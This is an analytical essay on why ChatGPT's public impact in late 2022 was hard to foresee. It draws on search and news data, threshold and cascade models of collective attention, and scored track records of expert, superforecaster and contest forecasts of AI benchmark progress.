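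Interest in AI had begun to rise several months earlier. In April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL·E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, and people began to discuss image generators online. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024), a study of Twitter in 14 languages, found that ChatGPT drew between 10,000 and 100,000 tweets a day, while no earlier AI tool of this kind had drawn more than 10,000. According to *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023), tweets and Google searches about AI in general were steady until about December 2022 and then climbed rapidly.

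In the first part of *How popular is ChatGPT?*, Stewart (2023) compared Google searches for OpenAI and ChatGPT with searches for familiar subjects, because Google reports only relative search volumes. Before ChatGPT's launch, Americans usually searched for OpenAI less often than for Blockbuster Video, a video rental chain that closed in 2014. After the launch, their searches for OpenAI rose about fifteenfold, to roughly the level of searches for Samsung. They searched for ChatGPT more often than for Taylor Swift, but only a third as often as for the word game Wordle.

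News coverage grew more slowly than the number of users. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) counted 748 headlines about ChatGPT and AI in December and 2,716 in February. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), which used a different sample, found that the average number of articles about AI rose from 132 a month in the six months before the release to 842 a month afterwards. At most outlets, between half and three-quarters of the later articles mentioned ChatGPT. At least 200 or so a month didn't, well above the earlier average for all AI articles, so journalists were also writing more about the rest of AI.

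### Rivals and governments in early 2023

Google reportedly declared an internal "code red" because a program that answers questions directly could threaten its search business. In January Microsoft agreed to invest up to $10 billion more in OpenAI. In early February Microsoft added a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, the same week. Fortune (2023) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had rushed Bard out to avoid giving the impression that Google had fallen too far behind.

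Bard ran on a version of LaMDA, which Google had held back for almost two years. Bard's first advertisement contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google's earlier caution was therefore reasonable, because people expect a search engine to be right. Google opened Bard to a limited number of users on 21 March, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4.

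South Korea's government had responded to AlphaGo within days, but the first national measures aimed at ChatGPT came about four months after its launch. At the end of March, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked the service there for about four weeks. In April, China published draft rules for generative AI, and Britain promised £100 million for a task force on it. In May, the White House called in the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and Altman testified before the US Senate. Schools had reacted sooner. New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on its network in the first week of January.

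### Newly useful, or newly public?

ChatGPT may have had such a large public effect because language models had just become good enough to be useful to ordinary people. If so, it was a threshold milestone, and a forecaster with the right measure might have predicted it. The rival explanation is that OpenAI let everyone try an ability that already existed, in which case the date depended on a business decision.

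The first explanation doesn't explain the timing on its own. Models of nearly the same ability had been on sale since early 2022, so the public should have noticed them then. The second doesn't explain why BlenderBot 3, which was also free and easy to try, didn't have a similar effect. A combination of the two fits the evidence best. Human feedback and the GPT-3.5 models had probably made chatbots useful enough by the spring of 2022, and the public found out when OpenAI released one at the end of the year.

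Some of the early interest was surely novelty. The analyst Benedict Evans, whom Willison quotes, argued that a chatbot looks like a finished product whether or not its answers are useful. Visits to ChatGPT's website soon stopped growing. *Has the ChatGPT bubble burst?* (Gordon, 2023) reported the first fall in traffic in summer 2023, and Business Insider's *Inflection's implosion and ChatGPT's stall reveal AI's consumer problem* found that visits peaked at 1.8 billion a month, then were flat or falling from May 2023 into 2024. These figures exclude the phone app, which OpenAI launched in May 2023.

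OpenAI's own data also show a dip in use. Chatterji and colleagues found that the first group of users sent somewhat fewer messages during 2023, but that their activity began to grow again in late 2024 and had passed its earlier peak by 2025. They credit both better models and people's gradual discovery of new uses. Weekly users reached almost 350 million after two years and 700 million by July 2025. Use lasted too long to be a passing craze, so the chatbot must have been useful to many of the people who tried it. But much of the later growth came with better models, so it is weaker evidence of how useful the 2022 version was.

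Someone who had used GPT-3.5 in the summer of 2022, and knew about LaMDA and Sparrow, could reasonably have expected a good public chatbot within a year or two. The month of release was much harder to predict, because OpenAI itself had decided that autumn not to release one.

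## Why public attention moves in jumps and is hard to forecast

OpenAI's staff knew when ChatGPT would come out and how good it was, but they greatly underestimated its audience. Social scientists had studied similar surprises for decades in riots, revolutions, pop songs and the news. One recurring cause is that people decide partly by watching what others do, so a small difference at the start can become a very large one. The classic works don't discuss AI, so applying them to ChatGPT is an inference.

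### A crowd with one person changed

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, studied choices that depend on how many other people have already made them. He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. (A threshold in this sense belongs to a person, while a threshold milestone depends on the ability of an AI system.)

In an example from Granovetter, 100 people are in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody joins. Granovetter pointed out that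 newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

In general, if *r* is the share of the crowd that has joined after a given round, and *F*(*x*) is the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, then

$$r_{t+1} = F(r_t)$$

and the process stops when *F*(*r*) equals *r*.

Sudden changes also occur when thresholds follow a bell curve. Granovetter set the average threshold at 25 and gradually increased the spread (standard deviation). The final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the spread passed about 12.2. An observer would get little warning, since an increase in the spread from 12 to 13 is enough to cause the jump.

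| Round | Rioters if the spread is 12 | Rioters if the spread is 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 |
| 7 | 4 | 12 |
| 9 | 4 | 23 |
| 11 | 4 | 94 |

Someone who watched the second crowd up to round seven and extended the trend in a straight line would expect about 18 rioters in round eleven. Knowing the average threshold would not help either, because it is 25 in both crowds.

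Chance also affects whether a crowd riots. Suppose thresholds are spread evenly across a city's population, and 100 people gather at random. Granovetter calculated that 37% of such crowds would contain nobody willing to start a riot, and another 14% would have one person willing to start but nobody ready to follow. About half the crowds would therefore produce at most one rioter, even though all were drawn from the same population. But an event that is unlikely on any one attempt can become likely over many. If each incident has a 10% chance of becoming a large riot, a city with ten incidents has a 65% chance of at least one large riot.

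Granovetter suggested using the model for the spread of innovations and rumours, so applying it to a new chatbot is fairly natural. Programmers and AI enthusiasts would have low thresholds, while other people would wait until friends or colleagues had tried it. Making the chatbot free and easy to use would lower many thresholds at once. On this view, a forecaster in 2022 who saw several companies working on chatbots could have been fairly confident that one would take off, without knowing which. Benchmark scores would have helped little, because they measure a chatbot's performance and not the thresholds of its potential users. This explanation of ChatGPT's rise is still a guess, and testing it would take data on how many acquaintances people had seen using the chatbot before they tried it themselves.

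The model also takes thresholds as given and assumes that everyone can see everyone else. Friendships can stop a chain reaction as well as spread it. When Granovetter's team gave friends more influence than strangers, the crowd that had ended with 100 rioters most often ended with one, and the crowd that had ended with one rarely got past five or ten.

### Obvious afterwards

Some surprises happen because people hide what they want. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) used this idea to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised even the people who led them. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. As late as December 1978, aides to the exiled Ayatollah Khomeini were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

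In Kuran's model, each person has a private preference *x*, from 0 for the government to 1 for the opposition, and expects a share *S* of the public to support the opposition openly. The person sides with the opposition when

$$F(S) + N(x) > f(1 - S) + N(1 - x)$$

*F* and *f* are the social rewards for supporting the opposition and the government, and each grows with that side's support. *N* is the satisfaction of being honest, which is larger when people's public position is closer to their private one. While *S* is small, even people who dislike the government may praise it. If an event raises *S* slightly, the most discontented people switch sides, which raises *S* again and makes it easier for others to follow. Outsiders can see *S* but not *x*, so a government can look strong until shortly before it falls.

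After a revolution, people stop hiding their grievances, so historians have plenty of causes to choose from. Some writers blamed Iran's revolution on falling oil revenue, but economic shocks in the same decade also hurt many people in Turkey, Brazil and India, where no revolution followed. Kuran cites experiments in which people who knew how an event had turned out overestimated how well they would have predicted it. Training reduced this bias but didn't remove it.

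The part about hidden preferences fits ChatGPT poorly, because few people had any reason to conceal an interest in chatbots. Most had never had the chance to find out whether they would like one. The part about hindsight fits much better, because it is easy to say now that ChatGPT was bound to succeed because it was free and simple, even though BlenderBot 3 was also free and simple and did not have the same success.

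Kuran adds that a social prediction can change the event it describes. Announcing that a revolution is likely may set it off or lead the government to prevent it. A forecast about a product could have a similar effect. If a respected forecaster had persuaded Google in early 2022 that a public chatbot would attract tens of millions of people, Google might have released LaMDA first, and the forecast of ChatGPT's success could have turned out wrong.

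### The same songs in eight worlds

Nobody can rerun November 2022 to see whether ChatGPT would succeed again, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran this kind of test with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Their website offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of whom came from a website for teenagers. Visitors could listen to a song, rate it and then download it.

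The researchers assigned visitors to groups at random. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs, and its downloads served as a measure of each song's quality. Everyone else could also see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided these people into eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made their popularity much easier to notice.

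In both experiments, all eight worlds had bigger hits and bigger flops than the group that saw no counts. The hits also differed from world to world. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The market shares of the best songs were the hardest to predict.

Salganik and colleagues concluded that experts may fail to predict hits even when they judge quality well and know what people like. When buyers influence one another, some uncertainty remains no matter how much a forecaster knows. But within a single world, the result looks sensible afterwards because most people seem to agree on the winners.

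The experiment suggests that quality helps people forecast hit products mainly by letting them rule out failures. A forecaster could have said with some confidence that a chatbot with poor answers would not last. A forecaster could also have safely predicted that a few songs would take a large share of the downloads in every world, but not which ones. By analogy, "some company will have a hugely popular chatbot by 2025" was a much easier forecast than "OpenAI will have one by January 2023". OpenAI's leaders also announced on Twitter that ChatGPT had reached its first million users, so the public could see how popular it was, much as listeners could see each song's download count.

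The song experiment could understate or overstate how much social influence affects a chatbot's popularity. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger outside the laboratory, where advertising and news coverage add to it. Their visitors also couldn't discuss the songs with one another. But people can check for themselves whether a chatbot helps with a letter or a piece of code, so quality probably matters more for a tool than for a song.

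### How news coverage piles up

News coverage is concentrated on a few events. Researchers call a sudden, sustained surge in coverage a *media storm*. *Two faces of media attention* (2014) compared storms in American and Belgian news and found that storm coverage was more concentrated on a few issues than ordinary coverage. In *When it Rains, it Pours* (2023), Litterer, Jurgens and Card collected storms from nearly two years of local and national online news. Most events got brief coverage or none, while a few stayed in the news for weeks. The typical storm peaked within days and then declined slowly.

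News coverage of a problem can surge without any change in the problem itself. In the decade before 2014, the *New York Times* published just over 100 articles a year about police use of deadly force. It published 705 in 2014, after a police officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, and 1,525 in 2020, after the murder of George Floyd. Between those years, coverage fell back to its earlier level. The number of people killed by American police showed no comparable jumps, staying between about 1,300 and 2,100 a year since 2010.

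In *Catching Fire in the News* (2026), Boydstun, Laufer, Card and Smith used 86 case studies to look for the causes of media storms. According to UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?*, they concluded that a storm needs a newsworthy event, a political background that makes it seem relevant, room in the news, and prominent people who talk about it. They still consider storms largely unpredictable because these conditions are hard to foresee. Some of the conditions are also easier to recognise afterwards. For example, an editor may not know how newsworthy an event is until other outlets have covered it.

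Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that many American social problems go through an "issue-attention cycle" that lasts years instead of weeks. At first only specialists worry about the problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people become enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly. They gradually realise how much a solution would cost, and become discouraged or bored. Attention then stays lower for a long time, with occasional revivals. It is still usually higher than before the cycle began, partly because the agencies and programmes created during the excitement still exist.

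Peters and Hogwood (1985) pointed out in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* that Downs relied on his own impressions. They tested his theory with 2,071 cases in which the US government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between 1933 and 1982. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the five areas where they could compare activity before and after the peak, it was on average 66% higher afterwards. Organisations are an indirect measure of attention, since a ministry can keep reorganising long after the public has lost interest, but the result supports Downs's claim that attention has lasting effects.

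People can also stop talking about a problem without changing their minds about it. Resources for the Future, an environmental research institute, reviewed a decade of American polls and found that few people still named pollution as one of the country's biggest problems, though support for protecting the environment had lasted.

Downs thought the stages could vary in length, and that the alarm could begin with a dramatic event "or for other reasons". So a forecaster who accepts the theory can expect interest to fall after a peak but can't predict when the peak will come.

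### Thirty-seven years of AI in the news

In the longest measured record, attention to AI rises less suddenly than these theories might suggest. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and paid people to classify the passages about AI. The share of articles that mentioned AI fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009.

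Deep Blue influenced what journalists wrote about AI, and chess was among the subjects most closely associated with the field in the second half of the 1990s. But Fast and Horvitz don't identify 1997 as a turning point in the amount of coverage. The large rise began in 2009, without a famous match. They were unsure of the cause, but noted that the rise followed a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers on the field's long-term effects. Coverage can therefore begin a lasting rise without a famous event, even though such an event may fill newspapers for a week and barely change the yearly total.

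Other studies find that the main increase came later. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* reviews several that put its start between 2014 and 2016, around or before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. In one, about 40% of all mentions of AI between 1991 and 2018 came from the last year. Another found that coverage in leading English-language outlets declined after 2018 and suggested that interest had peaked. A forecast made in 2021 by extrapolating that decline would have been badly wrong by 2023.

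ChatGPT brought a much larger change. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* reports that the number of headlines about ChatGPT and AI rose sharply from December 2022 to March 2023, whereas a typical media storm would have peaked and faded well before March. The study attributes part of the increase to further launches, including the new Bing and GPT-4.

The tone of the coverage changed too. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* used software to label the kinds of situation described in each sentence about AI. The share of articles with language about danger rose from 37.7% in the six months before ChatGPT's launch to 44.8% in the six months after. Two people read 400 of the sentences about danger and judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of those from before the launch and about two-thirds of those from after. The articles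 came from Google searches of 18 popular free news sites. These searches may favor recent pages, so the rise in volume is less certain than the change in tone.

### What lasted until 2024

Surveys show that public opinion changed more slowly than news coverage. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said "more concerned" was 37% in 2021 and 38% in mid-December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's launch. It reached 52% in the summer of 2023 and was still 51% in August 2024. The share who had heard "a lot" about AI rose less than concern did, from 26% in December 2022 to 33% the following summer.

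The increase in concern therefore took months to appear and had not faded by 2024. Some of the institutions created in 2023 also lasted, much as Downs expected agencies to outlive public excitement. Britain's task force, for example, became the AI Safety Institute that November. The early curiosity faded sooner than the concern, as the flat traffic to ChatGPT's website showed.

People also kept using the word "moment" after the interest it described had faded. By April 2024, commentators were announcing a "ChatGPT moment" for robots, for the music generators Suno and Udio, and for Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, found that popular interest in these products was negligible compared with interest in ChatGPT. OpenAI had not yet released Sora to the public, which may explain part of the difference, but anyone could try Suno. Impressive results and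 easy access were evidently not enough to attract the attention ChatGPT had received in 2022. The newsletter's author thought people used the phrase mainly because it attracted readers.

It is harder to judge whether public attention to AI will complete Downs's cycle. Downs thought a problem was likely to fade from attention if it directly harmed only a minority, powerful groups benefited from its causes, and it had no exciting qualities of its own. AI may meet the first two conditions, but it doesn't meet the third as long as companies keep releasing new and surprising systems. Applying Downs's conditions to AI in this way is an inference, and two years of surveys are too little to test it.

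### When a jump in attention is reasonable

A sudden rise in public interest can be a reasonable response to new evidence. Before ChatGPT, most people had no easy way to learn what a language model could do. They might have read about one, but they had also read many exaggerated stories about AI. Trying the chatbot for an evening gave them better evidence than any of those articles. Someone who had last used a chatbot in 2016 saw six years of progress at once and had good reason to be surprised.

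Some of the increase in concern was also a response to new facts. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* links much of the change in tone to particular uses that had become easier, such as writing fraudulent emails and cheating on school exams. But sentences about vague or unspecified threats roughly doubled as a share of sentences about danger. Journalists may have been imitating one another, or they may have had reasonable worries that were hard to state precisely, and counting words can't distinguish between these explanations.

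If people respond to what they have just learned, forecasters could measure part of the potential reaction in advance by asking a sample of the public what current AI systems can do and comparing the answers with test results. A wide gap would mean that many people were likely to be surprised, but forecasters could not tell from it which product would cause the surprise, or in which month.

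## Forecasts made before ChatGPT and how they turned out

No accurate forecast of ChatGPT's audience is known, but several groups had forecast what AI systems would be able to do by the time it was released. AI researchers answered surveys in 2016 and 2022, and experienced forecasters competed for prizes in 2021 and 2022. The researchers surveyed in 2016 got the overall pace of progress about right. The later forecasters mostly expected much slower progress in language and mathematics than occurred.

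### What researchers expected in 2016

In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked researchers from two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). They received 352 replies, a 21% response rate, and asked at least 24 respondents about each milestone. A milestone counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to.

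Levermore (2023) scored the median answers in February 2023. He judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, while the researchers' probabilities implied about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have been worse if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long (0.27) or two-thirds as long (0.29).

The researchers were less good at telling which milestones would come first. Someone who had given each of the 32 milestones a 30% chance would have scored 0.215, practically the same as they did. This is partly because Levermore's method rounds probabilities down. If a researcher gave a milestone a 10% chance by 2019 and a 50% chance by 2026, the method records 10% for the end of 2021. But the errors also followed a pattern, with writing and programming milestones coming sooner than the researchers expected and games and robotics milestones coming later.

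In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander scored the same forecasts in June 2023 and was much more impressed. By his count, six milestones came earlier than the median forecast and six later, and only one result fell outside the researchers' 90% range. The table gives some of his dates, along with the answers from a second survey in 2022.

| Milestone | Median forecast in 2016 | Median forecast in 2022 | Reached by mid-2023? |
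|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs, such as a sorting routine | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | No |
| Match the top competitors in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | No |
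| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | No |

Levermore and Alexander disagreed about only one milestone, the history essay, which Levermore thought no AI system had managed as of February. The essay is also Alexander's best example of an exact forecast, though the forecast date depends on how Grace's team worded the question. They asked some researchers for the year in which a milestone would have a 50% chance of being reached, and others for its chance of being reached within 10, 20 or 50 years. The first wording alone gives 2023, but Grace's team averaged the results from both and published 2026.

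The wording of the question mattered even more for distant events. Researchers gave AI an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, but put the automation of every occupation 122 years away. These are nearly the same event, so many respondents probably made up an answer on the spot.

The good score is suspect for two more reasons. First, Levermore and Alexander could check only what had been done publicly, so a feasible milestone such as Angry Birds would count as missed if no well-funded laboratory had attempted it. Second, a forecast of 2051 or 2066 scored well in 2023 simply because the event hadn't happened yet. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. The Putnam is for undergraduates, but after that result the 2051 forecast for it looks decades too late.

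### The same questions in 2022

According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), 738 researchers answered a nearly identical survey between 12 June and 3 August 2022. This time the forecasts did badly. Alexander now counted nine milestones as reached, and all nine had come before the median date. Eight had come so early that the researchers gave them less than a 10% chance of happening by then. (His count for the 2016 survey had included two more, on speech and video, so these totals are approximate.)

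Some of the nine milestones had been reached before the survey began. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professional poker players, including a World Series champion, yet the median researcher in 2022 expected this to happen in 2027. The researchers may only have distrusted a question about something already done. But Alexander's judges credited ChatGPT, released about four months after the survey closed, with five more milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

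Alexander suspects that people choose a wait that sounds right for the difficulty of the task, whatever the year. A researcher who always says "seven years" would correctly date a 2023 milestone if asked in 2016, but would be six years off if asked in 2022. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later, about half the shift this explanation predicts. If he is right, the researchers' success in 2016 was partly luck. They did respond to some evidence, though, since they moved their forecasts for the two mathematics milestones 24 and 29 years earlier.

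These researchers misjudged what AI could already do, which is *A* in the earlier formula for waiting time, *T* = (*L* − *A*)/*b*. Current abilities are easier to check than anything about the future. The next survey was conducted after ChatGPT's release, but its dates for the same milestones were only a year earlier on average, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

Users of the forecasting website Metaculus followed the field more closely. Alexander describes their estimates of when an AI system would pass a set of tests that included a college entrance exam, a video game and a long conversation with human judges. The estimated date fell from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3, rose most of the way back for no obvious reason, and fell again around April 2022, when Google published its language model PaLM. PaLM got little public attention, but it showed that larger models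 were still improving as the scaling laws implied. The estimate hardly changed after ChatGPT. These forecasters were reacting to the trend in capabilities, although swings of 15 or 20 years suggest they were not doing so very consistently.

### One analyst's forecasts for 2017

In January 2017 Miles Brundage published a list of forecasts for the year, with a probability for each. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) calculated a Brier score of 0.22 for them, but his published calculation includes a conditional forecast that he had meant to leave out. The remaining eleven score 0.21, only a little better than the 0.25 he would have got by answering 50% every time.

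Seven of the eleven forecasts came true, and in all four misses he had expected too much. He predicted that programs would play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge at a superhuman level, that speech recognition would be essentially solved, and that something impressive would happen in transfer learning (using what a system learned on one task to help with another). He also expected one of the top three programs in a StarCraft tournament to use deep learning, but the highest-placed program that used it came fourth.

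Brundage's forecasts from trends did best. Researchers tested AI systems on about 50 Atari games and scored them as a percentage of a professional tester's result. Brundage plotted the best median score achieved without special tuning for each game, which was about 150% in 2016, and continued the curve by eye. He gave an 80% chance that it would be between 300% and 500% at the end of 2017. A system called Ape-X reached 434%. The three forecasts he made this way have an average Brier score of 0.12. For speech recognition and Montezuma's Revenge, he instead trusted a few enthusiastic experts, and for transfer learning he relied on how fashionable the subject was.

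But Ape-X used far more compute than earlier systems. The best result Brundage knew of with resources similar to those of 2016 was 223%, which would have made his forecast wrong. As with AlphaGo, part of the progress came from a bigger budget, so extrapolating such a curve also assumes that spending will keep growing.

### Steinhardt's contest

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, set up a contest on the platform Hypermind. Experienced forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would have on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark was MMLU, the multiple-choice exam described earlier. Another was MATH, a set of competition problems for strong high-school students. The other two tested whether a program could recognise actions in videos and whether it could classify images altered to fool it.

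| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% range. The average participant stood to win only about $20 per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast of the 2026 MATH score from a group with a good record on AI questions, and the score in June 2022 was already higher than that group's median.

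The MATH record came from a single paper. Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* points out that Google published Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematics, on 29 June 2022, one day before the deadline. Until then the best published score was still about 7%. If Google had waited until July, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic. The forecasters still underestimated progress over the longer run, expecting 21% by June 2023, when the actual score was 69.6%.

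Extrapolation would not have helped much here, because a forecaster in 2021 had only a few scores close to zero to work from. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" found that scores rose very slowly as models got larger, and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms.

In July 2022, with Minerva's score known, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither surprised him much. The Metaculus forecast was about as good. In 2021, he had been surprised that the Hypermind forecasters expected as much as 52% on MATH by 2025. Before making his own forecasts, he listed possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and more training on mathematics, and estimated how much each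 would add. He forgot that larger models would also have more training text, but most of the improvements on his list happened. Two good forecasts are limited evidence, but they suggest that people could predict these scores a year ahead once they had a recent result to start from.

### A tournament that ended a month before ChatGPT

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where 169 superforecasters and experts answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They forecast and discussed the questions in four stages, and could earn rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. They made the last changes to their forecasts on 31 October, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

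By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred. QuALITY, one of the benchmarks, tests understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
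| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters were again wrong partly because they misjudged what AI could already do. In the opening stage, they were 95% sure that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%, but Minerva had already reached 50%. Some of them may have answered just before Minerva came out, and they later raised their forecasts, but Steinhardt still judged their final figures too cautious.

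The same forecasters overestimated progress in hydrogen production and carbon removal, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

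On all six of these questions, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The climate results suggest that specialists tend to expect a lot from their own field and happened to be right in AI, so their accuracy there may not show that their knowledge helped them.

Both groups also expected spending on AI to grow slowly, and predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost between $100 million and $180 million. Participants argued that costs had been stable for years, that large companies were cutting budgets and that recent growth could not last. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares their growth rates with those used by Epoch, a research group that tracks AI trends. The superforecasters expected 6% to 11% a year and the experts 6% to 20%,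 while Epoch used 34% to 91%. If spending started at $60 million in 2022, it would reach about $130 million in 2030 at 10% annual growth and $2.6 billion at 60%. The forecasts can't be scored until 2030, but the participants' range already looks far too low. According to a comment on Planned Obsolescence's article, the experts started with much higher figures and lowered them after the discussion.

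### People against a ruler

The Forecasting Research Institute compared its participants' forecasts with two simple rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that the past trend will continue. Individual superforecasters and experts easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but they didn't beat either rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, since individual errors partly cancel. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

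The choice of questions explains much of this, because many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Suppose a tournament asks about 20 independent disasters, each with a 2% chance. One forecaster knows the odds and answers 2% every time, while the no-change rule answers 0%. The chance that none of the disasters happens is 0.98^20, or 67%. In that case the rule gets a perfect score and the forecaster a slightly worse one, so the forecaster loses about two times out of three despite knowing the exact odds. The rule loses many points when a disaster does happen, but a short tournament will usually end before one does.

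Other questions concerned quantities that change slowly. Over two years, a straight line is hard to beat on these, and forecasters who adjust it for a news story or a clever argument will often make it worse. The result is weaker evidence about fast-moving subjects. On AI benchmarks, predicting no change would have failed badly, and a trend line's success depended on the earlier data. Brundage's trend line worked for Atari because scores had been rising for some time, whereas MATH scores had hardly moved.

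Grace and colleagues raised this problem in 2017. They cited a long study of political forecasting in which experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation, but hoped that AI experts could do better by using the field's regular trends. The tournament suggests that many people who know about a trend still don't trust it. Participants had reasons to expect slower growth in training costs, and Levy had similar reasons in 1989 to doubt his own trend line for chess.

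### How much four questions can show

If the four AI results in the tournament were independent, they would be strong evidence for the experts. The experts gave each outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, and multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1. But the results are not independent. A company that trains a larger model on more text will usually raise its scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY together, and Ruan and colleagues found that a single factor explained nearly 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores. If *n* questions all have a correlation ρ with one another, their average is worth about as much as

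$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent questions. With four questions and a correlation of 0.8, that is 1.2. The evidence for the experts is then closer to 3 to 1 than to 65 to 1, and the climate questions point the other way. Over all the resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups. It also found no link between short-run accuracy and people's estimates of long-run risks, so the results give little help in deciding whose view of the next century to trust.

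Surveyed researchers, Hypermind's forecasters and the tournament's superforecasters worked in different ways, and all underestimated progress in language and mathematics. Although the questions were few and correlated, one badly designed contest is unlikely to explain this shared error. But all three groups were forecasting the same few years of unusually fast progress, so their agreement is weak evidence that forecasters always underestimate AI. Predicting faster progress would have improved most of the forecasts made in 2022, but it would have worsened Brundage's four misses in 2017 and the 2016 forecasts for laundry and Angry Birds.

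## Forecasts made since 2023: what could be seen a year or two ahead

Steinhardt's contestants in 2021 had only a few scores near zero to extrapolate. Forecasters after ChatGPT had longer records to work from, and many of their forecasts can now be checked. They did well at predicting several benchmark scores a year ahead. They usually underestimated progress over longer periods, and they also underestimated AI companies' revenue. The main thing they overestimated was public concern about AI.

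### Compute and a combined index

The compute behind leading AI models grows about fivefold each year, according to the dashboard Globaia. Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, five times as much compute lowers a model's loss by about 8%. The growth in compute lasts only as long as companies keep spending more, and participants in the 2022 tournament seem to have badly underestimated that spending.

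A model's loss doesn't show which tasks it can do, and a single benchmark shows this only for a while. Epoch AI found that models tend to reach the top of a benchmark within one to three years. Its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* describes a scale that combines nearly 40 benchmarks to avoid this problem. The method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, adjusting both until they fit the known scores. If models A and B have taken one test, and B and C another, the index can still compare A with C.

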